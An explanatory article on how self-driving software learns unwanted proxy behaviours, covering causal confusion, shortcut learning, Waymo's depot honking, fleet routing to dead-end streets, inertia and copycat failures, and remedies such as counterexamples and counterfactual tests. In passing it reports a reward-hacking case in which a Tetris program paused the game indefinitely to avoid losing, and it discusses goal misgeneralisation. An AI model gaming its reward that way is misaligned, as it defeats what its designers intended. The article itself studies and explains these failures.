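# Unwanted behaviours learned by self-driving software, and how they are found and removed

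## How cars learn to drive from examples, and how a proxy gets in

Self-driving software steers, accelerates and brakes a car. Some systems drive for the whole trip, while others drive only while a person supervises. Engineers used to write most of the software's rules by hand, but they now train large parts of it on recordings of driving. A computer adjusts the software step by step until its output is close to what the recorded drivers did. Some companies also train the software in a simulator, where it receives rewards or penalties.

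Training on examples spares engineers from having to foresee every situation, but the software also learns habits that nobody chose. In the recordings, the right reason for braking nearly always appears alongside other cues, such as nearby cars, certain kinds of street, or the driver's own earlier movements. The software can come to rely on these cues and ignore the reason. It then drives well until it meets the cues without the reason and brakes for nothing, or meets the reason without the cues and fails to brake.

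### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a pipeline of four stages. Perception turns raw sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, plus a map of where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning, done by software called the planner, chooses the car's path and speed. Control converts the chosen path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

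An engineer who finds a fault in such a pipeline can check what each stage passed to the next and see where the error began. But information is lost at every handover. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception stage may score well on an accuracy measure that has little to do with good planning, and that the planner may receive a simplified scene that leaves out useful information.

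Companies have responded by training the stages together, so that an error in the final path also adjusts the earlier stages. Engineers call this end-to-end training. Tesla, Wayve and Waymo all now train this way, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a journalist's comparison that draws on an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive. The term refers to the training method, and the software can still have separate parts.

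The driverless taxi company Waymo, for example, lists three learned components in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One combines camera, radar and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser light) into objects and other descriptions of the scene. Another, a model that handles both images and language, deals with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The third, a decoder, uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. A separate validation layer in the car then verifies that path. This layer is a runtime check, a system that can reject or override the planner's choice while the car is driving. Waymo does not say there how much of the validation layer is itself learned. When one of these cars does something odd, an outsider therefore has several possible causes to consider, and training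 may not have shaped all of them.

### Copying the driver

A car's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the policy predicts the driver's action from the recorded input. Guan and colleagues still rank it as the most scalable source of training, because recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful.

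The method fits in one line. Take N recorded situations. For situation number i, the recording contains what the car sensed, oᵢ; a navigation command such as "take the next right", cᵢ; and what the driver did, aᵢ. The policy π has a large set of adjustable numbers, θ. Up to a constant factor, the formula in Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, is:

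θ* = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

Here ℓ measures the mismatch between the policy's action and the driver's, for instance the squared difference between their steering angles. The goal of training is to find the settings θ* that minimize the average mismatch.

This formula doesn't include the driver's reasons, so any input that helps predict the action lowers the average error, even if it had nothing to do with why the driver acted. In an example from *CausalVAD* (2026), if the other cars in the training data brake mostly at junctions, the planner may learn to slow down for the junction itself.

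An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a recording holds 1,000 moments, 100 of them at junctions. At 98 of the junctions the car ahead brakes, and so does the driver. At the other two the road is clear and the driver carries on. Nobody brakes anywhere else. The rule "brake at junctions" is wrong twice, an error rate of 0.2%. The rule "brake when the car ahead brakes" would never be wrong if the software always saw the car ahead correctly. But if the software misses the brake lights five times, in glare or rain, the error rate is 0.5%. A training procedure that minimises average error will then pick the junction rule, and the car will brake at every junction, even when the road is clear.

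The junction is a proxy, meaning a sign, measure or score that accompanied the right reason for an action in training and that the policy uses instead of that reason. When the proxy is an input that predicts the driver's action but did not cause it, the fault is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on because the driver has braked.

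### Three ways in

In the junction example, the proxy got in through a misleading input. The recorded drivers behaved properly, but the data contained a coincidence that predicted their behaviour. The same thing happens outside driving. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and achieved a reasonable score largely by using each hospital's pneumonia rate.

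A flawed example or label causes problems even when the policy copies it faithfully. A label is an annotation on a recording, such as the position of a lane or the action the driver should have taken. If the label is wrong, or if the recorded drivers habitually break a rule, the policy that repeats the mistake has the lowest average error. The recording itself is the proxy for good driving here. Guan and colleagues stress that even a faultless recorded path is only one driver's choice on one occasion, when other safe choices were available. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which Geirhos and colleagues also describe, learned from past human decisions and came out biased towards men. The case combined flawed examples with a misleading input, and removing applicants' names did not cure the bias because the tool could still infer gender from the names of all-women colleges.

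Flawed rewards arise in reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and adjusts itself to get a higher score. Waymo trains its driving software this way in simulation, in addition to training it on recordings. A person has to define how the score is calculated, and the definition only approximates what that person wants. For example, one program told to play Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing.

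The distinction matters mostly because each problem needs a different fix. Engineers can hide a misleading input, or collect data in which it no longer predicts what the driver does. Neither step helps if the recorded drivers were doing the wrong thing, and better recordings will not correct a badly written reward.

### Why nobody notices

Geirhos and colleagues use the word shortcut for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They demonstrate this with a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

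The usual test could not have caught this. Developers normally split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so a coincidence that holds in the first part also holds in the second. In the star-and-moon pictures, rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have scored well. More data of the same kind does not solve the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large collections usually contain such coincidences. Developers therefore need to test on data from a different source.

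A car can meet situations unlike those in its training data because the city or the weather is new, or because of its own mistakes. A policy that drifts slightly towards the kerb reaches a position that few recorded drivers were in, and it may then make a worse mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. The paper's remedy reduces this worst case considerably by letting the policy drive, asking the expert what to do in the situations it gets into, and adding those answers to the training data.

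Under new conditions, a system may stay competent but pursue a goal that happened to match the intended one during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A car with this fault would carry out the wrong manoeuvre fairly well, without swerving or stalling.

### How testers look for a proxy

An open-loop test compares a planner's output with a recording of a human driving. The planner proposes a path, and the tester measures how far it lies from the path the human took. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but the recording plays on whatever the planner proposes, so they don't show what its choices would lead to. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained many driving models, tested them in the CARLA simulator, and found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they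 drove. Part of the reason is that steering errors that fall randomly to the left and right make a car wobble a little, while errors of the same average size that always fall to the left put it off the road. The same experiments found that better-chosen recordings and error measures predicted driving quality considerably more closely, so an open-loop score is still weak evidence of how well a model drives.

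In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect what it encounters next, so the test exposes the drifting and compounding mistakes. Closed-loop tests cost more, and differences between a simulator and a real street can hide a fault or produce one that wouldn't occur on the road. A test can also show that a car brakes at empty junctions without identifying what triggers the braking.

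That last question calls for a counterfactual test, which repeats the situation with one thing changed and checks whether the behaviour changes too. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to finished planners without retraining them. It deletes one object at a time from the planner's internal description of the scene and measures how far the planned path moves. A separate calculation uses the object's position, speed and type to estimate whether it could affect the car at all. An object is a suspected proxy if removing it shifts the plan even though, by this estimate, it could not affect the car.

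They applied the method to SparseDrive, a published planner, using recorded city driving. On average, objects that could matter had 9.5 times the influence of objects that could not, but in individual frames the most influential irrelevant object displaced the plan as strongly as a relevant one did. Suppressing the suspect objects changed the standard open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would hardly have revealed the problem. The deletions show what the planner depends on, but judging whether that dependence is a fault relies on the geometric calculation, which I don't expect to be right in every case. A parked van beside the road may never enter the car's path and still be a good reason to slow down, since a child could step out from behind it.

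Faults in cars already on the road can also lead to a recall. In the United States, a recall is a maker's formal report of a safety defect together with its remedy, which may be a software update sent over the air. A recall is good evidence that the maker has reported some behaviour as a defect, but it is no evidence that the car learned that behaviour, since hand-written rules can be defective too.

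### The tank detector, and how sure anyone can be

In the best-known story about a proxy, an army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network was perfect on the original pictures but no better than chance on new ones. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

It probably never happened. The writer Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of the story from several decades and found that they disagree about the decade, the country, whose tanks they were, and whether the giveaway was cloud, time of day, trees or how the film was developed. None leads back to an original report. The most likely source is the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in about the early 1960s on a network that detected tanks,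 where he suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone checked. Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall worked on tank recognition in that period, but the way they prepared the images seems to have removed overall brightness, and Kanal later remembered the project as a success. Gwern also thinks that the story exaggerates how often this kind of failure ruins a modern system.

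People thus came to treat a plausible guess as a finding because it was repeated, and the same can happen with guesses about cars. For each case that follows, the evidence for the cause has one of three grades. The cause is *shown by intervention* if somebody changed the suspected cause, kept everything else the same and saw the behaviour change. It is *stated by the developer* if the explanation comes from the company that built the software and outsiders cannot check it. It is *only inferred* if the explanation rests on how the car behaved. When robotaxis honked at one another in a San Francisco car park, for example, nobody could tell from the honking alone whether training or a hand-written rule had caused it.

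## Robotaxis honking at each other in a San Francisco car park

Apartment buildings overlook the car park at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco's South of Market neighbourhood, where Waymo's driverless taxis wait and recharge between rides. In the summer of 2024 the taxis honked at one another at all hours, and Waymo needed about three weeks and several software changes to stop them. The honking came from a safety feature Waymo had deliberately added, and no source shows that the cars learned it from data. However, the feature relied on a cue that indicated danger on the street but meant very little in a depot, and training can make software rely on such a cue without anyone intending it.

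### From the first honks to the last fix

Waymo's cars began using the full lot on 28 July 2024, according to a post quoted in SFist's *Waymos infuriating SoMa neighborhood with cacophony of 4 am horn honking* (2024). They came back at quiet times of night and got in one another's way. Neighbours heard a few honks at first and many more as the lot filled up, some at four in the morning. One neighbour, the software engineer Sophia Tung, pointed two cameras at the lot and started a round-the-clock livestream on 5 August. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that she noticed the honking got worse when cars bunched up or a queue backed up into the street.

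On 12 August, Waymo acknowledged the problem in the Los Angeles Times article *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*. It said its cars "may briefly honk" in its parking lots, and that it had found the cause and was working on a fix. Randol White, who lived next door, objected to the word "briefly" because he was hearing the horns several times a day and at all hours. *San Francisco residents fed up with self-driving cars that won’t stop honking* (Marcus, 2024) reported Waymo's explanation a day later. A spokesperson said the company had recently introduced a feature that honks "if other cars get too close while reversing toward us". The feature worked well in the city, but Waymo had not expected it to go off so often in its own lots, and had now updated the software.

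The patch quietened the lot. Marcus reports that the livestream on Wednesday 14 August showed scores of taxis manoeuvring in the tight space without mass honking. But Tung told The Verge (*Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*) that on the first night after the patch, several cars missed the entrance and drove into a cul-de-sac beside her building, where they jammed and honked. Waymo said the patch had stopped the honking in the lot but led to the jam on the street, according to Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024). Waymo installed a second fix that Wednesday. It also closed the cul-de-sac to its cars and gave the neighbours ice cream.

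The car park was quiet for a couple of days. Then, early one morning that weekend, so many cars returned at once that they queued in the road. One reversed towards the car behind, which honked and backed up, and the cars behind it did the same. The Verge's report dates this to Sunday, while Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* dates the renewed honking to 4 a.m. on Saturday.

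On Monday 19 August Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, appeared on Tung's livestream to apologise. Engadget reported that all the taxis had by then received an update that solved the problem, but NewsNation reported that the update was still to come. Either way, the honking seems to have ended. Tung said there had been none on Sunday night, and The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024), published at the end of September, treats it as over. Waymo gave no count of honks before and after the update, so the evidence for the repair comes from a webcam and from neighbours whose sleep was no longer disturbed. Although Waymo monitors its fleet, neighbours and reporters brought the fault to public attention.

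### An intended feature

Nihalani said on the livestream that Waymo wanted fewer collisions, including those in which its car would not be at fault, so it made its cars honk to get the other driver's attention (Pena, 2024, *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*). Kothari (2024), in *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other*, points to a video in which a Waymo at a red light honks at a garbage truck reversing towards it. The truck's driver may not have looked behind him, and the horn may make him stop.

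A vehicle reversing towards the car at close range is thus a proxy for a collision that a warning could prevent. This proxy is often accurate on the street, but in a depot cars back up close to one another all night to park. The reversing car there has sensors all round and nobody inside to hear the horn.

The evidence for this cause is graded *stated by the developer*. The timing supports it because Newser dates the feature to January 2024, about half a year before the cars took over the full lot and the complaints began. The patches also changed the behaviour, but they don't isolate the cause, since nobody outside Waymo knows what they altered or what else changed at the same time.

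Waymo did not explain in its statements how the software decides that a reversing car is too close. Kothari writes that the cars "are programmed to honk", and IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* also uses "programmed", but Waymo's own word was "feature", which could be a hand-written condition, a trained model, or some of each. Training probably shaped the part that recognises a reversing vehicle, but the honking would still not be an unwanted behaviour learned from the data, because Waymo wanted its cars to honk at reversing vehicles.

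### How engineers decide when a car should honk

Waymo's *Sounds of the self-driving car* (May 2016) describes how the company, then Google's self-driving car project, developed its cars' use of the horn. Engineers designed the software to recognise when a honk might alert another driver, such as one swerving into the car's lane or backing out of a blind driveway. At first the horn played only inside the car, so that mistaken beeps would not confuse anyone on the road. Test drivers noted whether each beep was appropriate, and the engineers used the notes to refine the software. When a car was facing the wrong way, for example, the software had to distinguish a driver about to go down the wrong side of the road from one halfway through a three-point turn.

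Google let the horn sound outside once the honking had improved. By then its cars gave two short, quiet pips when a vehicle was slowly reversing towards them and one long honk in an emergency. That was eight years before the trouble at Second and Harrison, but no source shows whether the 2024 feature was developed from the earlier reversing signal. Google wrote that it had "taught" its cars to honk, but in the process it described, people read the drivers' notes and improved the software, which is different from training a policy on thousands of honks marked good or bad.

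In this method, test drivers judged every beep, but they could only do so in places where the test cars went. A test driver sitting in the San Francisco lot would surely have marked the first honk there as pointless. This stage also had the same weakness as an open-loop test, because the horn played inside the car and nobody outside could react to it.

Cruise, a robotaxi company backed by General Motors, at first designed its cars to avoid honking so that they wouldn't add to the city's noise. It added honking after reviewing its collisions. Its cars had 36 in their first million driverless miles, and Cruise attributed seven of them to another driver backing into its car. In *To Honk or Not to Honk, That is the Question* (2023), Cruise explains that its engineers went through past contacts with other road users, picked out those that a honk might have prevented, and described each by the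 type of road user, its distance and its speed of approach. The car had to honk early enough for a person to react, but not at everything that moved nearby.

Cruise switched the feature on in its driverless fleet in August 2022. It reports that collisions which honking could have prevented then fell to a fifth, though it gives no counts, and other changes to the cars may have helped. From October 2022 to May 2023, a fleet of more than 200 cars honked about six times a day in total, or roughly once per car every 33 days. That is a good sign that the cars were not a nuisance on the streets where they drove, but it is not evidence of how they would have behaved in a crowded depot. Cruise says in the same post that even a friendly beep may sound unfriendly in a quiet neighbourhood at two in the morning, yet the factors it names for deciding when to honk include neither the place nor the hour.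 It also mentions testing a "honking prediction model", which may be a trained model, but does not explain how its engineers built it.

### How a car could learn the same fault

In this invented example, a company trains a policy to copy the honking of careful human drivers, who honk only at a real hazard, such as a vehicle about to back into them. The training recordings contain 10,000 moments on the street, 100 of which contain a real hazard. Reversing lights are visible in 95 of those 100 moments and in 5 of the other 9,900.

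The rule "honk at reversing lights" misses five hazards and causes five unnecessary honks. That is 10 errors in 10,000 moments, or 99.9% accuracy. A sounder rule would be to honk when a vehicle is closing in and will not stop in time, but this requires the software to estimate distance and speed. If poor estimates lead to 15 errors, training that minimises the average error will favour the reversing-lights rule, just as it favoured the junction in the earlier braking example.

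A random test set of 1,000 such moments would include, on average, only one of the ten where the rule fails, and a single mistake would look like bad luck.

Now the car goes to a depot, where it sees reversing lights 500 times and meets one real hazard. It honks 500 times. At most one of those honks has a good reason, compared with 95 in 100 on the street, although the policy is the same.

To find out whether the policy responds to reversing lights or to the hazard of an approaching car, a tester has to stage each without the other. In one scene, a car rolls backwards down a slope towards the test car with its reversing lights off. In another, a parked car has its reversing lights on. A policy that responds to the hazard honks only at the rolling car, while one that relies on the lights honks only at the parked car. Some policies might need both signs and stay silent in both scenes, so the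 tester also needs the ordinary case of a car backing up with its lights on. For a proper counterfactual test, the tester then switches off the parked car's lights and checks whether the honking stops.

### Four remedies

The company could add counterexamples by recording the 500 depot moments, labelling the 499 harmless ones "no honk", and training again on all 10,500 moments. The lights rule would then make 509 errors, far more than the 101 of a policy that never honks, so training would no longer favour it. But the rule "honk at reversing lights, except in a place that looks like the depot" would make only 11 errors, ten on the street and one for the depot hazard it misses, while the rule based on distance and speed would make at least 15. Training could therefore replace one proxy with another, and the honking would return at a depot with a different fence or in a queue outside the gate.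 Counterexamples from supermarkets, garages, ferry queues and many depots would make a cue about the place less useful, but somebody has to think of those places and record them.

Hiding the input means training the policy without the reversing lights, for instance by masking them in the camera images, so that it has to use distance and speed. On the street, errors then rise from 10 to 15, because the lights come on before the car moves and so give the earliest warning. The policy may also still be able to detect reversing without the lights. A car halfway out of a parking space is probably reversing whether or not its lights are visible, and a policy can learn this, much as Amazon's hiring tool could infer gender after names were removed.

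With an overriding rule, engineers leave the policy as it is and add a runtime check, which might block any honk unless the other car is within two metres and still approaching. Anyone can understand such a rule, and it takes effect without retraining. But parking cars come within two metres of one another, so many of the false honks in the depot would get through. A rule against honking at cars of the same fleet would work better there. According to Pena, Waymo said around the time of the livestream that it would love to have a feature that identifies other Waymo vehicles. A same-fleet rule might have prevented the honking in the lot, the cul-de-sac and the queue, but it would not stop the car from honking needlessly at a human driver parking outside a supermarket. And because such checks can only block honks, the car would still give no warning of the five street hazards without reversing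 lights.

The quickest remedy is to switch the horn off by location. Inside the depot, this stops all the false honks, but also any honk for the one real hazard. That is reasonable where empty cars move at walking pace, but less so where staff walk among them to plug in chargers. Outside the depot, the cars still honk as before. Waymo's first patch had these results. The lot fell silent, but the cars then honked in the cul-de-sac and later in the queue on the road. The Verge assumed that the restrictions applied only inside the lot, which is plausible, but Waymo's public statements do not describe what it changed.

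If the honking is waking neighbours at four in the morning, the company should probably use the location switch that day. It should not treat the fault as repaired, because the policy still honks at lights everywhere else. Of the four fixes, varied counterexamples are the best way to change that, and tests with the rolling car and the parked car would show whether they had worked.

### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

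Each car in the queue outside the lot reacted in the same way to the one in front, so when one car reversed, a row of cars honked. The chain might have ended at the second vehicle if it had been a human-driven van. Waymo had encountered a similar problem three years earlier, though it did not involve honking.

*Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (Chafkin, 2022) recounts how Jennifer King, who lived on a dead-end stretch of 15th Avenue in San Francisco, woke to a loud hum at 2 a.m. one night in 2021 and saw a Waymo backing out of her driveway. The cars drove to the end of the street, turned round and left, as many as 50 of them on some days. They still had people behind the wheel, and when residents asked what they were doing, they said the cars were "programmed". According to NPR's *Self-driving Waymo cars gather in a San Francisco neighborhood, confusing residents* (2021), Waymo said that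 signs discouraging through traffic on Lake Street forced cars heading north on 15th Avenue to make a U-turn, and that its cars were obeying the same rules as everyone else. This explains why the cars turned, but not why so many drove up the street. The turning stopped soon after a local television station showed it.

Educated Guesswork's *Self-Driving Vehicles, Monoculture, and You*, a blog post that draws on computer network engineering, considers two explanations for the case. The first is a misaligned incentive: the system that chose the routes may have counted only time saved, or wear on the cars, and given no weight to residents' sleep. The scoring would then be at fault, and a single car would show the same problem on a smaller scale. The second explanation is simply the number of cars. Most drivers have turned round in a stranger's driveway at some point, and nobody minds until dozens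 of cars do it every day.

The post favours volume as the explanation, though it says incentives are also part of the problem. Its best evidence is that cars sometimes lined up to make the turn, which wasted Waymo's own time. A system designed only for speed should have sent some of them elsewhere. This argument is fairly persuasive, but nobody can confirm it without the routing software, and Waymo's account of the street signs fits either explanation. The cause is only inferred, and no source shows that training produced the behaviour.

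The repair depends on which reading is correct. In another invented case, turning in the driveway saves each of 50 cars one minute over the next-best route. If engineers add a 20-second penalty for each turn, all 50 cars still come. A two-minute penalty keeps them away, but they all move to the next-best street because they run the same software. To spread them out, engineers must cap the number of cars per street or make the cars' choices vary. Network engineers have long faced this problem when a server restarts and every computer tries to reconnect at once. They make each computer wait a random time before trying, and wait longer after each failed attempt. Educated Guesswork calls it puzzling that Waymo, which can see its whole fleet, did not do something similar.

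The pattern recurred in Atlanta in 2026. A resident of Battleview Drive, another dead-end street, counted about 50 empty Waymos between six and seven one morning, according to WSB-TV's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*. When a neighbour put a child-safety sign in the road to keep them out, eight cars got stuck trying to turn round. Waymo said it had worked with its fleet partner to address the "routing behavior", according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, but did not say what had caused it. The partner's involvement suggests that the problem was where the fleet sent its cars rather than how each car drove, though this is a guess.

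A cautious habit can also cause trouble when many cars share it. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and caused traffic jams. The company explained, in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before going on. One car's pause delays only a few people, but the fleet passed 7,000 dark signals that day, by Waymo's count, so even rare pauses would have added up. Testing one car at one dark signal, or in one driveway, won't reveal this kind of fault. To find it in advance, a developer has to simulate many copies of the car on the same streets at the same time.

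## Policies that copy the driver's last action instead of reading the road

The honking shows the effect of a misleading cue, but Waymo wanted its cars to honk at reversing vehicles, so the case doesn't show how a policy learns to rely on such a cue in training. Researchers have used simulators to produce policies that do learn to rely on misleading cues. Because they controlled the training, they could change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changed.

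de Haan and colleagues illustrate the fault with two policies that learn from the same recordings of a human driver. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's braking accurately, but on the road only the policy with the masked dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the brake light on the dashboard is on. That light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so this policy never starts braking for a pedestrian.

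This is a thought experiment, and nobody built the two cars. The experiments that go with it used games and simple control tasks.

### Why extra information can hurt

The reason is easier to see in a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. One arrow runs from the pedestrian to the driver's decision to brake. Another runs from the braking a moment ago to the dashboard light now. No arrow runs from the light to the driver's next decision, since the driver would not brake more often if a mechanic wired the light to stay on. The light still predicts braking very well in the recordings, because the pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there.

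The link between the brake light and braking depends on a human driving. Once the policy is driving, the light shows whether the policy itself has just braked. If it has not, the light is off, and a policy that relies on the light will not start braking. Testing on new recordings will not expose the fault, because a human is driving in those too. The telltale sign is that the policy drives worse when it has more information.

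de Haan and colleagues looked for this sign in five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. Hopper is a one-legged robot, and the other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Programs that had already learned the tasks supplied the demonstrations. In one version of each task, the researchers added the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol on the screen in the games. In the other version, they put random noise in place of the number or left the screen alone. Networks of identical design then learned from the same demonstrations.

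Policies that could not see the previous action came closer to the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that could see the previous action was better at predicting new recordings but worse at playing the game. The two versions differed only in their input, so the cause is *shown by intervention*, although the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves.

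Similar evidence comes from a setting closer to real driving, where nobody deliberately added a proxy. Wang and colleagues compared driving policies with and without a record of the car's recent positions in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and de Haan and colleagues reprint the results. The policy with the record was better at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but it covered only about half the distance of the other policy and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

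### Finding the right inputs by trial

Masking works if an engineer knows which inputs to mask, but recordings alone may not show this. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the demonstrator's action. The previous action, which they had added to the inputs, carried 0.65 bits, while the two genuine causes carried 0.38 and 0.71. A standard statistical check measures how much each input adds once the preceding moment is known. By that measure, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so the check would have rejected the genuine causes along with the previous action.

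Their remedy is to try out different sets of inputs. It starts with a single network that can work with any subset. A row of switches, G, has one switch per input, where 1 keeps the input and 0 blanks it out. Training looks for the network settings φ that minimise

the average of ℓ( f_φ(X ⊙ G, G), A )

over the recordings and over random choices of G. X is the full input, A is the demonstrator's action, and ℓ is the mismatch, as in the formula for behaviour cloning. The symbol ⊙ means that each input is multiplied by its switch. The network f_φ also receives G, so it can distinguish a blanked input from one that really is zero. Every subset is equally likely to come up, and the finished network can act as a different policy for each.

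The next step is to find the subset of inputs with which the policy drives best. In the version that uses driving trials, the procedure picks a subset, runs the policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. It then estimates how much each input raises or lowers the reward, and picks promising subsets more often in later episodes. At the end, it keeps the inputs that raise the reward.

Suppose a car has two inputs, the view of the road and the dashboard light. It scores 90 with the view alone, 40 with both, and 10 with the light alone or with neither. On average, the view adds (90 + 40)/2 − (10 + 10)/2 = 55 points. The light adds (40 + 10)/2 − (90 + 10)/2 = −25 points, so the procedure switches off that input.

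With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets. MountainCar has three inputs, so its eight subsets would be easy to test one by one. The researchers summarised each Pong screen in 30 numbers, which gives about a billion subsets, and each UpNDown screen in 50, which gives about a million billion. Estimating one weight per input avoids having to test every subset, but it assumes that an input is worth the same whichever other inputs the policy receives. The estimate could mislead if an input helped in one combination and hurt in another.

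A second version of the procedure uses an expert's answers instead of rewards. It still runs the subset policies to collect situations. It then asks the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most, and favours the subsets whose policies match the expert's answers.

Trial runs worked well in these tasks. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen episodes brought the policy's score close to that of a policy that had never seen the previous action, and the procedure identified the right inputs. Trial runs also closed the gap between the two policies in Pong and UpNDown. Expert queries helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

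Camera images are harder because they don't arrive as a list of separate causes, so the remedy relies on another network to split each image into numbers that each describe one thing. When the researchers deliberately mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the score fell from −137 to −145 with driving trials and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They validated the remedy only in these artificial settings. For a car, the driving trials would also have to be run in a simulator, since some of the input subsets leave out the pedestrian.

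### A stopped car stays stopped

A car's own speed can mislead a policy in the same way as the dashboard light. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording stores ten moments per second. The driver stays still for 299 moments and pulls away at the last one. The rule "if the car is standing still, do not accelerate" is wrong in only one of those 300 moments, even though it ignores the traffic light. A car that follows this rule may stop correctly at a red light but never move again after it turns green.

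In their 2019 work on behaviour cloning, Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They studied it in the CARLA simulator with a policy that received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The policy learned from recordings of a programmed driver that had full knowledge of the simulated world. Their benchmark, NoCrash, requires the car to reach a destination in time without a collision, in an empty town, regular traffic or dense traffic. In the hardest condition, both the town and the weather are new to the policy.

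A trip counted as an inertia failure if the car made no attempt to accelerate for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. In the empty town under the hardest condition, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips and ran out of time on 4%. With 100 hours of training, it completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. Some of those timeouts may be cars that were just slow. They do not seem to come from stricter obedience to traffic lights, because the 100-hour policy crossed 78% of the lights on red, compared with 64% for the 10-hour policy.

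Codevilla and colleagues explain that most extra recordings repeat a few common behaviours, so variety grows more slowly than the amount of data. But more data did not always make results worse. In the new town with familiar weather and no traffic, the policy trained on 100 hours of data ran out of time less often than the one trained on 10 hours (8% against 13%).

Their remedy is to make the network also estimate the car's speed from the image alone while it learns to drive. This encourages it to notice visual signs that go with speed, such as a clear road, a bend or a green light, so it should depend less on the speed reading. Under the hardest condition, the change raised success from 66% to 90% in the empty town and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still stalled.

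The improvement is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because the second task changes everything the network learns from images. A counterfactual test would give the policy the same image with a different speed reading. Without such a test, the claim that low speed triggers the stalling is very plausible but only inferred.

Chance in training also has a large effect on how a policy drives. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. One crashed into other vehicles much more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no hazard. Across repeated training runs, success rates in traffic could change by as much as 42%. A remedy may therefore look better or worse than it is if only one trained policy is tested per method.

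### The copycat problem

Removing the speed reading is not enough if the policy sees several images in a row, because the differences between them reveal how the car was moving. Engineers have good reason to include earlier images, because a single image does not show how fast the car ahead is travelling.

A policy can work out the driver's previous action from recent images and repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They expect it when a driver's successive actions are very similar and the input makes the previous action easy to recover. Everyday driving generally meets the first condition, because a driver who is braking at one moment was usually braking the moment before.

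They tested the idea on six simulated robots. The policies received the current and previous joint positions but not the joint speeds. To detect copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each policy's next action from its last nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the prediction error for the imitator was about an eighth of that for the expert. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move, like the stalled cars.

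One remedy trains three networks together. An encoder summarises the recent inputs, and a decoder uses the summary to choose the next action. The third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the *previous* action from the summary, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

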